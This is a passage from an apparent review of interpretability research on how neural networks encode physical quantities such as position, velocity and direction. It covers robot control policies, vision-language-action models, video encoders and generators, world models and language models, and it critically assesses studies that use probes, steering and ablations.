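In policies that balanced a pendulum, the units roughly divided the plane of angle and angular velocity into quadrants. One unit distinguished clockwise swings in the lower half of the circle from corrections of positive velocities near the top. In a simulated running robot, one unit followed the phases of the gait, and another peaked when the robot was in danger of tripping. In a driving policy, one unit's activation depended on the car's heading error and its distance from the centre of the lane. This policy received only camera images, so its result is the most informative about hidden state.

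A tree can make a simple unit look more specialised than it is. The balancing unit computes one weighted sum, u = θ + 0.5ω. If tilt and velocity are independent and normally distributed, its average activation is 1.2 when both are positive, 0.4 when only the tilt is, −0.4 when only the velocity is, and −1.2 when neither is. A tree that splits each variable at zero would therefore divide the unit's behaviour into four "strategies". Wang and colleagues' plots of average activation over the whole state plane are a better guide, since a weighted sum produces straight diagonal bands there.

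The gap was largest in a later worm-inspired design, at 0.39 for driving, compared with 0.14 to 0.20 for the other architectures. For running it was 0.22, compared with 0.15 to 0.19. So even in the best networks, the leading unit was far from the only one to carry a stage. The stages also come from the units' own trees, which makes units and stages more likely to match. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their trees use data from only one moment at a time, and that the state variables, which people choose in advance, may not be enough to describe what a policy has learned.

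### Displacement from a hidden goal

Animals solve a similar problem when they walk to a place they can no longer see. Neuroscientists trained three monkeys to steer through a virtual plain with a joystick. A target appeared on the ground for 0.3 seconds and then vanished. The plain had no lasting landmarks, so the monkeys had to keep track of the target using the visual motion their steering produced. To do this, they needed only the distance and direction from themselves to the target, not the separate position of either on the plain.

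The researchers recorded from area 7a in the parietal cortex. Of the 244 neurons they analysed most closely, 52 per cent were tuned to the animal's velocity, 37 per cent to the target's distance or direction, and 58 per cent to hand movements. Many neurons were tuned to several of these. A linear decoder's estimates of the target's distance and direction had an average correlation of 0.66 with the true values.

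The decoder's errors also matched the monkeys' errors. When a monkey stopped short of the target, the decoder typically underestimated the distance, by a median of 13 centimetres. When the monkey went too far, the decoder overestimated it by 11 centimetres. This is better evidence than decoding accuracy alone that the monkeys used the decoded signal, because it suggests that they acted on the same mistaken estimate. The match is still a correlation, and another brain area could have supplied the estimate to both area 7a and the muscles.

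The researchers then trained a network of 100 recurrent units on a similar task. The network received its own velocity and a brief signal for the target's position, and it had to steer so that its path ended at the target. Its units became tuned to the remaining distance and direction, although the network did not have to output either. They were also tuned to velocity and to the steering output, and the researchers found no specialised groups of units. The decoder's errors correlated with the network's stopping errors at 0.55, compared with 0.29 for the monkeys.

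Changing the joystick's sensitivity or pushing the monkeys off course altered the neurons' tuning to the target's location much more than their tuning to velocity or hand movement. The network showed the same pattern after the researchers retrained its recurrent connections to cope with these changes. They kept its input and output connections fixed, which largely explains why its tuning to velocity and steering stayed the same. Changes in recurrent connections would therefore be enough to produce the pattern, but the monkeys' brains may not have changed in that way.

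### Agents trained by reward

That network learned from examples of where its path should end. Reinforcement learning gives an agent only a reward for what it achieves, so the training signal contains even less information about which variables to represent.

*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023) describes agents that had to reach a point at a given displacement from their start and could sense only their own movement. Their networks consisted of fully connected and recurrent layers, and nothing in the design encouraged them to form a map. The agents succeeded about 95 per cent of the time in buildings new to them. They followed walls, took shortcuts and used information from roughly the last 1,000 steps of an episode.

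The researchers found maps of the surroundings in the agents' memories, as well as individual units that detected collisions. The agents have no camera or touch sensor, so collisions are hidden from them. They can presumably infer a collision when they try to move forward and move less far than they should. The maps were selective and depended on the task, as one would expect if the agents remember mainly what helps them act.

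Control policies can also use hidden variables other than position. *Emergent behavior and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking turbulent plumes* (2021) reports that recurrent agents trained to find the source of an odour carried by a simulated wind came to represent head direction and the time between encounters with the odour. The agents needed only a few steps of history to follow a plume that kept its direction, but they needed a longer memory when the plume changed direction unpredictably. In these changing plumes, they seemed to rely on the plume's local shape rather than the wind direction. A probe for wind direction might therefore find a correlated variable that the agents don't need.

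### Linearising a policy around one state

Control engineers have their own tools for asking which parts of a system respond to its inputs and which affect its outputs. Moon (2025), in *From Black-Box to White-Box*, applies them to the hidden units of a trained network. The method picks one input and approximates the network around it with straight lines:

δh = B δx, δy = C δh.

Here δx is a small change in the inputs, δh the resulting change in the hidden units and δy the change in the output. Two scores follow for each unit i:

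- controllability, Σₖ Bᵢₖ², which measures how strongly the inputs move the unit;
- observability, Σₘ Cₘᵢ², which measures how strongly the unit moves the outputs.

These are the squared slopes that small-noise experiments estimate, one with noise in the inputs and the other with noise in the unit. For the balancing unit, the row of B is (1, 0.5) and the controllability is 1.25. The row shows how much tilt and velocity each drive the unit, which can't be recovered from the total.

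Moon then combines the scores into a measure of each unit's importance. The square roots of the eigenvalues of BBᵀCᵀC, called Hankel singular values, rank patterns of hidden activity by how strongly they link input and output. For each pattern, Moon squares the unit's share and multiplies it by the pattern's singular value, then adds the results across patterns.

Moon's first example shows a flaw in the combined score. The network has one input, two hidden layers of two units each, and one output. Moon's matrix C contains only direct connections to the output, so both first-layer units have an observability of zero. Yet one of them receives the highest importance, 0.191. With a single input, the only pattern that counts is proportional to B, so the ranking depends entirely on how strongly the input moves each unit. A first-layer unit with no outgoing connections could rank first, even though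 it would have no effect on the output. From Moon's numbers, the output's true slopes with respect to the two first-layer units are about 0.27 and −0.37. Including the indirect paths in C would avoid the false zeros.

The scores also apply only near the chosen input. In a second example with two inputs and six hidden units, moving to an input where most units were nearly inactive reduced the largest singular value from 0.198 to 0.060 and changed which units ranked highest. In a policy, a unit could therefore matter while a pole is falling and hardly matter when it is upright. Moon's examples are toy networks, so the method's value for finding physical variables in control policies is untested. The method also treats the network as static and ignores how an action changes the next input.

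### Vision-language-action models

The most capable general-purpose robot policies that researchers have examined in this way are vision-language-action models. They take camera images, a written instruction and often the robot's joint readings, and output movements. Most build on a large network already trained on images and text. Finding a mug's position inside such a model is more informative than finding a joint angle, because the model may receive joint readings as input.

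*How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (2026) tests whether a model uses the robot's own state. In each of 180 situations from 45 tasks, the study runs the model twice with the same image, instruction and random noise, once with the true state and once with the state switched off. The current state worked best when it entered through the vision-language part of the model. A short history of states, from which a model can work out velocity, worked most reliably when it entered close to the part that generates actions.

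*Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) identifies single units related to speed and direction. Each unit in a feedforward layer adds a fixed pattern to the activity that later layers receive. Because these policies still contain a language model, the researchers could find relevant units by checking which words each pattern makes more likely. Changing those units' activations altered the behaviour of a simulated robot and a real arm without further training.

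The intervention shows that the units can influence speed, but their link to the word "fast" does not show that their activation tracks the arm's speed without a tuning curve to confirm it. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) adds that speed and acceleration depend on how behaviour develops over several steps, so its method adjusts the chosen units continually during the movement, using either a standard feedback controller or one trained by reward.

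Other work reads quantities from whole layers. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, fitted linear probes to four models on simulated and real robot data. State variables were generally easier to read than actions. They then used the probes for steering. If a probe with weights w predicts a value x̂ above an allowed maximum x_max, the smallest change in the layer's average activity that brings the prediction down to the limit is

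(x_max − x̂) w / |w|².

For w = (3, 4) and a prediction 0.1 too high, this adds (−0.012, −0.016), which lowers the prediction by exactly 0.1. The formula guarantees a change in the probe's prediction, but not in the robot's behavior. In tests with one of the models, π0.5, steering helped keep a simulated and a real robot within set limits while they continued to perform their tasks.

Buurmeijer and colleagues averaged each layer's activity over all positions in the input sequence before fitting the probes. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) cites a study of five such models by Grant and colleagues, who found that this averaging destroys information critical to the actions. This loss may be one reason the probes read actions less well than states.

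*The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of the difference between reading a variable and controlling it. It studies the model OpenVLA-OFT on one simulated task, in which a robot arm puts two mugs on two plates. In unseen episodes, linear probes on the last layer before the action network predicted the mugs' current heights with an R² of about 0.96 and their horizontal coordinates with an R² between 0.58 and 0.87.

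Jeong and colleagues also tested whether they could use the layer's activity to predict where a mug would be after eight actions. A probe that ignored the actions predicted the mugs' later heights with an R² of only 0.64 and 0.62. Adding terms that multiply the layer's activity by features of the actions raised this to 0.95 and 0.96. These terms help because an action's effect depends on the current state. For example, raising the gripper lifts a mug only if the gripper is holding it. Jeong and colleagues conclude that the layer encodes what an action will do to the objects. However, the probe receives the actions separately and learns their effects from the simulator, so a more cautious reading is that the layer encodes the facts about the current state that determine the outcome.

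The steering experiments compared several directions in the layer's activity. One was the ordinary probe's direction for the quantity's current value. Another accounted for how the model's action network turns activity into movement and how those movements should change the quantity. The table gives the median change in millimetres between steering strongly down and strongly up, so a successful direction has a large positive value.

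| Quantity to increase | Direction that includes the action network | Ordinary probe direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper height | +9.8 | −4.2 | +0.6 |
| White mug's height | +12.9 | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| White mug's closeness to the plate | +11.9 | −11.3 | −1.8 |
| Gripper's closeness to the other mug | +9.3 | +2.9 | −0.4 |

The ordinary probe direction often moved the quantity the wrong way. Jeong and colleagues attribute this to the direction not accounting for how the policy uses the layer. The sign could reverse because the policy corrects for the change. In the balancing controller, for example, increasing the represented tilt makes the controller push harder against the tilt, so the real pole moves in the opposite direction. A regression network should instead report a larger angle when its represented angle is raised.

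The direction that worked increased the quantity steadily in 138 of 140 tested states. This does not show that the policy normally uses a representation of the mug's height, because the method searches for any change in activity that produces suitable actions, and the layer it changes feeds directly into the action network. The direction also combines activity from the whole layer, so the result does not show whether a single unit encodes the height.

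Jeong and colleagues repeated the steering each time the model planned new actions, and the effects accumulated. After 2.4 seconds, the gripper was 20 centimetres from the white mug when they steered it away, 11.8 without steering and 9 when they steered it closer. Steering towards the other mug reduced the gripper's distance to that mug from 26.9 to 24.1 centimetres, but the arm still headed for the white mug first.

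## Motion and position in video models and learned simulators

A control policy needs the parts of the physical state that affect its actions. Video models are trained to predict video, or a compressed version of it, rather than angles, positions or speeds. To fill in missing parts of a clip, though, a model has to put objects in the right places, which depends partly on how they are moving.

### Two kinds of encoder and a rolling ball

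In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) studied two families of video encoders, V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2. Both are transformers that cut a clip into patches, each covering a small square of the picture over two frames. In every layer, attention heads pass information between patches, and a feedforward network then processes each patch separately.

V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2 were both trained on video clips with many patches hidden. V-JEPA 2 learned to predict an encoder's activations for the hidden patches, and VideoMAE-v2 learned to reconstruct their pixels. Joseph and colleagues froze the weights of three sizes of V-JEPA 2 and the largest VideoMAE-v2, and fitted probes to every layer.

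The main stimuli were 392 simulated clips of a ball rolling across a floor, seen from above. The ball moved in one of eight directions at one of seven speeds, from 1 to 7 metres per second, with seven random starting places for each combination. Each clip had 16 frames and lasted two thirds of a second. In another 280 clips, the ball started at rest and a constant force accelerated it.

Most of the probes were linear and received the average activation over all patches. For direction θ, they predicted cos θ and sin θ.

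### The depth at which direction becomes readable

In V-JEPA 2, speed and the size of the acceleration were readable from the first layers. Direction became reliably readable only about a third of the way through the network, at layer 8 of the 24-layer version. Joseph and colleagues call this region the Physics Emergence Zone.

The same region mattered for IntPhys, a test that pairs possible videos with impossible ones, in which an object might vanish, change from a cube into a cone or jump off its path. For all three sizes of V-JEPA 2, a probe's accuracy at telling the two kinds apart rose from about 50 per cent (chance) to between 85 and 95 per cent about a third of the way through the network, then peaked in the middle layers and declined towards the output. A probe that detected shuffled frames showed a similar rise, but probes for counting objects or classifying photographs did not.

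The layer at which direction becomes readable depends partly on what the probe receives. Early layers already contain some information about direction, but it is tied to particular places in the picture. A probe that receives the average of all patches can combine this information and does moderately well, while a probe that receives one patch becomes reliable only between layers 7 and 8. From then on, probes trained on one half of the picture also work much better on the other half. The sharp change is therefore in how widely the network spreads the information.

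On clips with several moving objects, the probes for individual objects showed the same rise but fitted much worse, with R² below 0.4. The evidence is therefore strongest for one ball on a plain floor.

*What, Where, and How*, by Musa, Forghani and colleagues, also probed V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, and shares two authors with the study by Joseph and colleagues. Camera motion was most readable 60 to 70 per cent of the way through the models, which suggests that different kinds of motion can become most readable at different depths. Probes for intuitive physics stayed near chance. This conflicts with the high IntPhys accuracy, which may therefore depend heavily on the choice of videos and probes.

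### Blocking local attention

Some attention heads in the Physics Emergence Zone mostly combine information from patches that are close together in space and time. To find out what produces the direction signal, Joseph and colleagues blocked attention between nearby patches in this region while the network was running, then measured how well the probes did. The picture is 14 patches wide, and the clip has eight time steps.

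| Attention blocked | Direction, R² | Possible or impossible, % correct | Photographs, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3 | 33.7 |
| Within 7 patches | 0.93 | 62.2 | 33.5 |
| Within 3 time steps | 0.83 | 51.9 | 30.3 |
| Within 3 patches and within 1 time step | 0.14 | 61.7 | 33.1 |

Blocking local attention hardly affected the classification of photographs, which needs no motion. Joseph and colleagues conclude that direction and plausibility rely on a shared mechanism, but in the last two rows the two abilities seem to depend on local attention in different ways. Blocking three time steps reduced the plausibility judgement almost to chance but left direction fairly readable, while the combined block did the reverse.

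This experiment shows which connections produce a direction that probes can read. It doesn't show that V-JEPA 2 uses the direction to predict hidden patches, because the researchers measured the probes' accuracy, not the model's predictions.

### Single units tuned to direction

Joseph and colleagues also tested single units in the feedforward networks of V-JEPA 2. For each unit at every patch and time step, they fitted a separate regression on cos θ and sin θ, as described earlier, and scored it on clips left out of the fit.

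At the end of the Physics Emergence Zone, most units were strongly tuned to direction. Their activation followed a cosine-like curve as direction changed, and their preferred directions covered the full circle. In the first layer, the tuning was weaker and disorganised.

A unit that responded to only one of the eight directions would reach an R² of only 0.29 in a cosine fit, so high scores do indicate cosine-like responses. But for each unit, the population plots keep only the best score among the many patches and time steps with the same preferred direction, which inflates the scores. The first layer was plotted the same way and still looked disorganised, so inflation alone can't explain the ring of preferred directions.

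The researchers found no such ring for speed, which is unsurprising because speeds lie along a line. They fitted a parabola to each unit's response to speed, which can detect a response that peaks at an intermediate speed as well as one that rises steadily.

Joseph and colleagues measured the tuning of single units but did not remove them or add noise to them, so the experiments don't show how much any one unit matters. When they changed the activity within the plane of the ring, it had little effect on the direction that a probe read.

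### How many features must change together

To estimate how many dimensions carry direction, Joseph and colleagues fitted a linear probe, removed the directions it used from the activity, fitted a new probe to what remained, and repeated this until the probes failed. If the columns of Q are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span one probe's weights, each removal replaces the activity h with

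h − QQᵀh.

By this method, direction occupied roughly 40 to 50 features in the Physics Emergence Zone and up to 80 near the output. The plausibility judgement needed about 20 features.

To steer the model at layer 8, they fitted 25 probes for cos θ and sin θ, together covering 50 dimensions, on 240 clips. They then changed the activity in these dimensions in 103 other clips so that the probes would read 90 degrees. A separate probe, fitted only to those 103 clips, measured the result. Before steering, its reading differed from 90 degrees by 82.9 degrees on average, since the balls were rolling in all eight directions. Steering with one to five probes left an error of more than 50 degrees, and steering with 20 reduced it to 11.9 degrees.

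A redundant code would produce this pattern, because changing a few of many copies barely moves a reading that averages over them.

Imprecise probes could also produce it. Suppose a single direction u in the activity carries cos θ, but a probe fitted to a small sample points 30 degrees away from u. Removing the probe's direction leaves a component of u with half its original length, since sin 30° = 0.5. If there is little noise, the next probe can still read cos θ perfectly, and the procedure counts a second dimension that isn't there. The layer has 1,024 dimensions, so probes fitted to 240 clips could easily have such errors. The estimate also varied between analyses, from 50 dimensions in the steering experiment to 136 with a longer sequence of probes at the same layer.

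The separate probe has a similar weakness. When its input has more dimensions than there are training clips, a linear probe can fit almost any labels on those clips. A stronger test would steer the encoder's activity and run V-JEPA 2's own predictor on the hidden patches to see whether the ball's predicted position changes.

### Steering a plausibility judgement

Plausibility appears much easier to steer in Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*. Alam used the smaller VideoMAE-base, which has 12 layers, and trained a probe on IntPhys to predict whether a video was impossible. At layer 5 the probe was right 70.1 per cent of the time. Alam then added a multiple α of the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1, to the activity of every patch:

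h′ = h + αw/|w|.

With α = 5, the probe rated every test video as almost certainly impossible. With α = −5, it rated every one as possible.

Alam used the same layer-5 probe to choose the steering direction and to measure the result. The probe computes a score, w·h + b, where h is the activity averaged over the patches, and then converts the score into a probability. Adding αw/|w| to h raises the score by exactly α|w|, whatever the network represents. When Alam changed the activity at layer 5 itself, a large enough α was therefore certain to produce the result. Joseph and colleagues avoided this circularity by measuring the steered direction with a separate probe.

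Alam also added the vector at each of the other layers. Changes in layers 0 to 4 altered the judgement at layer 5, which shows that the shift persists through the layers in between. Changes in layers 6 to 11 had no effect, but they could not have affected a probe at layer 5 wherever the model represented plausibility. This result therefore does not support Alam's conclusion that the relevant representation lies at layer 5 or earlier.

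The probe's accuracy is another reason for caution. It was 69.8 per cent at layer 0, almost the same as at layer 5. A single early layer does little to track objects across a clip, so the probe may be using local cues that differ between the possible and impossible videos. Alam's method changes activity in an encoder, which produces no video, and Alam leaves decoding the steered activity into pictures to future work. The experiment tests one direction in the activity, not individual units.

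### The argument against separate physical variables

A physics engine, the software that moves objects in a video game, stores each object's position and velocity as separate numbers and reuses them in every calculation. Some cognitive scientists think people predict physical events in a similar way, while others think that they rely on rules specific to each kind of problem. Joseph and colleagues compare their findings with what an engine would do:

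| A physics engine | Finding in the video encoders |
|---|---|
| Derives changes in motion in stages | Acceleration is readable as early as velocity |
| Stores horizontal and vertical velocity | Speed is readable early and direction later |
| Reuses the same variables for every task | Direction and plausibility occupy nearly perpendicular subspaces |
| Stores each variable in a few numbers | Direction occupies dozens of dimensions |
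| Keeps each object's state in one place | Direction becomes readable from many patches |

They conclude that the encoders' representations are distributed and specific to each task, but that these are sufficient for physical judgements. The strongest evidence that they are distributed is that direction can be read from all over the picture and that most of the tested units vary with it. This evidence holds even if imprecise probes inflate the number of dimensions.

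The finding about acceleration is weaker because of how the clips were made. Each ball starts at rest and accelerates at a constant rate, so its speed at any moment and the distance it has travelled are both proportional to its acceleration. For example, a ball accelerating at 6 metres per second squared reaches 4 metres per second by the end of the clip. Acceleration and average speed are perfectly correlated in these clips, so a probe could predict acceleration from speed or distance travelled. Clips with varied starting speeds would separate acceleration from speed.

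The argument from perpendicular subspaces has a different gap. At layer 8, the direction subspace had 136 of the 1,024 dimensions. A random subspace of that size would contain 13.3 per cent of any unrelated vector on average, and this one contained 12.9 per cent of the plausibility subspace. Joseph and colleagues conclude from this overlap, which is no greater than chance, that the plausibility judgement does not reuse direction.

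But a network could compute plausibility from direction and still show no overlap. Suppose a ball rolls in direction θ₁ in the first half of a clip and θ₂ in the second. Whether it has reversed depends on cos(θ₁ − θ₂), which is uncorrelated with the cosine or sine of either direction when all directions are equally common. A later layer could store this comparison along an axis perpendicular to those for θ₁ and θ₂, even though the network used both directions to compute it. One could test for reuse by removing direction from an early layer and checking whether the plausibility judgement in later layers gets worse.

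### An earlier direction code in the same model

*Causal State Variables in V-JEPA 2 Latents* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the 24-layer version of V-JEPA 2, that the model encodes motion as a latent variable with a causal function. The study used 400 synthetic clips with eight directions of motion. A probe identified the direction with 96 per cent accuracy at layer 4 and 100 per cent by layer 7.

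Part of the conflict is in the wording, because layer 7 is next to the layer where Joseph and colleagues found their transition. The real disagreement concerns layers 4 to 6, where the type of score could make a large difference. An eight-way classifier only has to rank the correct direction first, while a regression has to predict the direction's cosine and sine accurately.

Suppose a layer carries the horizontal and vertical velocity, v cos θ and v sin θ. A linear classifier can then identify all eight directions perfectly, because the speed v changes only the size of its scores and not their order. A linear regression can't divide by v to recover cos θ and sin θ, so its predictions are too small for slow balls and too large for fast ones. With the speeds that Joseph and colleagues used, its highest possible R² is the square of the average speed divided by the average of the squared speeds,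 or 16/20 = 0.8, even though the classifier would be 100 per cent accurate.

Averaging over patches could also help a probe in the early layers, since Joseph and colleagues found that such probes read direction in earlier layers than single-patch probes did. The starting positions could help too, because a ball that starts somewhere in the middle and rolls right spends most of the clip further right than one that rolls left. In the clips of Joseph and colleagues, the ball's average horizontal position correlates at about 0.65 with its horizontal velocity. If all the balls in a data set started at the same point, the average position would reveal the direction completely, and a probe could read it without any representation of motion. Fitting both kinds of probe to both sets of clips would show which of these differences matters.

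The subspace for direction takes up 57 per cent of the layer's dimensions, about 580 of 1,024, so the study does not find a compact variable either. Removing the subspace at layer 7 had an effect 43 times as large as removing random directions, which is good evidence that the subspace is special. The ratio was 54 for a larger version of V-JEPA 2 and 5.3 for real videos.

The study also reports that subspaces with only moderate alignment (0.35 on its scale) retained 99 per cent of the causal effect. This fits the redundant code that Joseph and colleagues describe, because different sets of dimensions in such a code can have the same effect. Both studies find a widely distributed direction code, but they differ over whether it counts as a state variable. Both intervened on subspaces, not single units.

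### Position in a video generator

V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2 are encoders that output representations, whereas video generators produce clips that can be compared with a simulation. Jain and Wu (2026) made this comparison in *RIGIDBENCH*, using simulated objects that fall, bounce, roll down ramps and collide. They also probed one of the generators, Wan 2.2, a diffusion transformer that starts from random noise and removes it over many steps to produce a video.

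Jain and Wu gave Wan simulated clips instead of letting it generate its own, so that they knew the physical state behind each measurement. They added noise to the clips at five levels, passed them through Wan and recorded the activity after every block of layers. The simulator supplied masks showing which patches belonged to which object. They averaged the activity over each object's patches to get one list of activations per object and moment, then used probes to predict the object's state from that list.

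From the first block onwards, linear probes could decode the object's position and whether it was touching something. They decoded orientation, velocity and angular velocity only weakly throughout. Nonlinear probes sometimes found signals for velocity, but these did not persist across blocks and noise levels.

Jain and Wu also probed a network with the same architecture but random weights. Those probes also did better than chance, because the input and the arrangement of patches already contain spatial information. The linear probes did better on the trained network, so training makes position easier to read. Further training on 5,000 simulated clips strengthened the signals for position and contact and reduced the error in the generated objects' paths by about a fifth.

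The weak results for velocity fit how Wan works. It processes all moments of a clip together, and position is readable at each moment. Attention can compare neighbouring moments whenever motion matters, so the activity for one moment doesn't have to include velocity. Jain and Wu caution that their results aren't directly comparable with those of Joseph and colleagues, who averaged over whole clips of a single ball.

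The training objects may explain some of the weak orientation results. More than half of the 16 objects were fruits or balls. The rotation of a plain round object is almost invisible, so a probe could fail even if the model represented every visible rotation.

Jain and Wu then tested whether Wan uses the position signal. As in the direction experiments, they repeatedly fitted probes to find a subspace for position. They removed this subspace from the network's activity as it ran and measured how much Wan's training loss rose. This loss is Wan's error in predicting how to turn the noisy clip back into a clean one. For comparison, they removed a random subspace with the same number of dimensions and, in a separate test, high-variance directions, scaling the second removal to take out as much variance as removing the position subspace did. Removing the position subspace raised the loss far more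 than either comparison, whether the changed activity passed through the remaining blocks or went straight to the output stage.

The second comparison matters because damage to a network often depends on how much activity an experimenter removes. Jain and Wu matched that amount, so they have good evidence that denoising depends on these directions. The directions might still carry the location of picture content in general, such as edges and backgrounds, since even the random network held spatial information. A more specific test would be to move the represented position and check whether the object appears in a different place. Jain and Wu's tests also do not show whether any single unit in Wan carries position.

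### A curve for the position of a car

A small model of the Mountain Car task allows a closer look at how a network might move an object. In this standard control task, a car in a valley has to rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb out. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict the next picture from the current one and an action, without ever using the car's position as a target. A convolutional encoder turns each picture into 64 activations, a recurrent layer combines these with the action and its own memory, and a decoder outputs the change from the current picture to the next.

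They found the code for position as follows:

1. Run the simulation for 100 episodes with a partly random controller, and store the encoder's activations with the car's true position.
2. Divide the range of positions into 100 bins and average the activations in each bin that contains any data.
3. Fit a smoothing spline, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces, through the averages. Bins with more pictures have more influence.

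The resulting function s(p) gives 64 activations for every position p. The researchers fitted a separate spline to each activation, so each coordinate of s(p) is one unit's smoothed tuning curve for position. They analysed the curve s(p) as a whole and did not report which units had monotone, bump-shaped or irregular tuning.

The curve bends back on itself, so its two ends, which correspond to the car at the left wall and at the goal, are close together even though those positions are the furthest apart in the valley. Across pairs of positions, the straight-line distance between activations therefore barely predicts how far apart the positions are along the curve.

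To move the car from position p₀ to p₁, one can follow a straight line between their activations h₀ and h₁, or follow the curve. For t from 0 to 1, the two paths are

(1 − t)h₀ + th₁ and s((1 − t)p₀ + tp₁).

Wurgaft and colleagues moved the car from −0.4 to 0.4 in 20 steps. Along the curve, the decoded pictures showed it driving smoothly up the hill. Along the straight line, the car blurred or appeared in an ambiguous place, then jumped to its destination.

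Suppose, for example, that the activity for different positions lies on a semicircle of radius 2. Its left end, (−2, 0), stands for one position, its right end, (2, 0), for another, and its top, (0, 2), for the position halfway between them. The midpoint of the straight line between the two ends is (0, 0), which is equally far from every point on the semicircle, so a picture based on it is likely to mix all the positions. Moving halfway along the curve instead gives (0, 2), which stands for only the halfway position.

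A linear probe doesn't solve this problem, because it can predict a variable well along a curved code and still give a poor direction for steering. In the Mountain Car model, a linear probe predicted position with an R² of about 0.95. In the semicircle example, the horizontal coordinate is a reasonable probe for position, since it rises steadily from one end to the other. But increasing it by 2 from the top of the semicircle leads to (2, 2), where the probe predicts the right end. The nearest point on the curve is 0.83 away and only halfway from the top to that end.

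The jumps have a related cause. The real curve folds, so a straight line can pass close to a distant part of the curve. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* explains that the activity then matches a valid but wrong position, and the car appears there.

The evidence for probe steering comes from an interactive figure by Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks. Each picture in the figure is a weighted blend of the 20 recorded frames whose activations are nearest to the steered activity, rather than an image produced by the decoder. The blend is blurred when those frames show the car in different places, so the blur is a useful measure of how far the steered activity is from the recorded activity.

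A numerical test in the paper has a similar limitation. Wurgaft and colleagues convert each activity v into probabilities for the car's position, which they call the model's behaviour. If μ_b is the point on the curve for bin b, its probability is proportional to

exp(−|v − μ_b| / 0.5).

In the semicircle, (0, 2) gives the middle position about 286 times the probability of either end, while (0, 0) gives all positions the same probability. Distances along the activity curve correlated at 0.996 with distances along the corresponding curve of probabilities, compared with 0.06 for straight lines. A search for activations that would produce a smooth series of probabilities also led back to the curve. But the probabilities come from distances to that same curve, so the close agreement is largely a result of how they are calculated. The decoder's pictures are better evidence that following the curve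 changes the model's output sensibly.

It is more puzzling that a linear probe on the encoder's activations predicted velocity with an R² of about 0.90. Wurgaft and colleagues describe the encoder as receiving one picture at a time, and a single picture should not show which way the car is moving. The recurrent layer is a more natural place for a velocity code because it has a memory, but the researchers fitted their curve only to the encoder and only for position.

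Musa and colleagues applied the same approach to larger models, using splines to change camera motion in the representations of video encoders. Splines gave smoother and more coherent sequences than straight lines. Both interventions change a whole layer's activity together and do not test individual units.

### Planning with small predictive models

Joint-embedding world models are learned simulators that, like V-JEPA 2, learn without reconstructing pixels. They turn each image into a short list of numbers, called a latent, and learn to predict the next latent from the current one and an action. Training needs an extra rule to keep them from giving every image the same latent, which would make prediction trivially perfect.

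One such model, LeWorldModel, predicts one step at a time. Gao and Xu (2026), in *Fast LeWorldModel*, replaced this with a network that predicts the latents after one action, two actions and so on, all directly from the current latent. To plan, both versions try many action sequences and prefer those whose final predicted latent ẑ is closest to the latent z* of a picture of the goal, with the cost

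|ẑ − z*|².

In the Push-T task, an agent must push a T-shaped block into a given position and orientation. Both versions succeeded 96 per cent of the time, compared with 78 and 74 per cent for two other models. An extra check that compares two ways of predicting the same final latent raised the success rate of the faster version to 98 per cent.

This success is indirect evidence that the latents contain the block's position and orientation. If they omitted the orientation, a block in the right place at the wrong angle would have the same cost as a correctly placed one. The planner chooses its actions by comparing latents, so it is clearer here than in most probe experiments that the model uses this information.

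It gives no evidence about single units, though, because rotating all the latents together would leave every planning cost unchanged. The extra rule doesn't favour particular units either, since it pushes the latents towards a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction.

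## Spatial coordinates and counts in language models

The language models in these studies receive only text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and are trained to predict the next token. A continuous quantity can still help with that prediction. For example, a town's latitude affects which words are likely in a description of its climate.

For every token, a transformer keeps a long list of activations called the residual stream. Attention heads add information from earlier tokens to this list. Feedforward networks compute a layer of units from the list and add the result back to it. The activation function gives these units a privileged basis, but the residual stream has none, so a quantity could be encoded along any direction in the stream.

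### Coordinates and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of places, people, artworks and news stories through the Llama-2 models. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name and fitted probes to predict either latitude and longitude or a date. The table gives R² on unseen names for the largest model, which has 70 billion weights.

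| Quantity | Names | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates, whole world | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Coordinates, United States | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Coordinates, New York City | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Year of death, historical figures | 37,539 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Release date, songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Publication date, headlines | 28,389 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

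A probe could fit well even if the model doesn't encode coordinates. For example, if the model has one feature for each country, the probe can give each feature a weight equal to that country's latitude, which puts every town at the centre of its country.

Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving whole countries out of the probe's training data. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. Random guessing gives 0.5. Leaving out a place's country raised this error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probe put the missing countries in roughly the right direction, but not in the right position. Leaving out a century of historical figures hardly changed the error (0.115 and 0.119). They call this weak evidence for a real coordinate code, because features for regions larger than countries could produce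 the same result.

### Units for space and time

Gurnee and Tegmark also searched for feedforward units whose input or output weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe. When they projected the residual stream onto the weights of the best matches, the result followed the true coordinates or dates for every type of name in the data. They call these units "space neurons" and "time neurons".

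The projection is not quite a tuning curve, because one set of input weights determines only part of a unit's activation. Each unit in Llama-2 multiplies two weighted sums, one of which first passes through a nonlinear function. Output weights determine which direction a unit writes to, but not when it is active.

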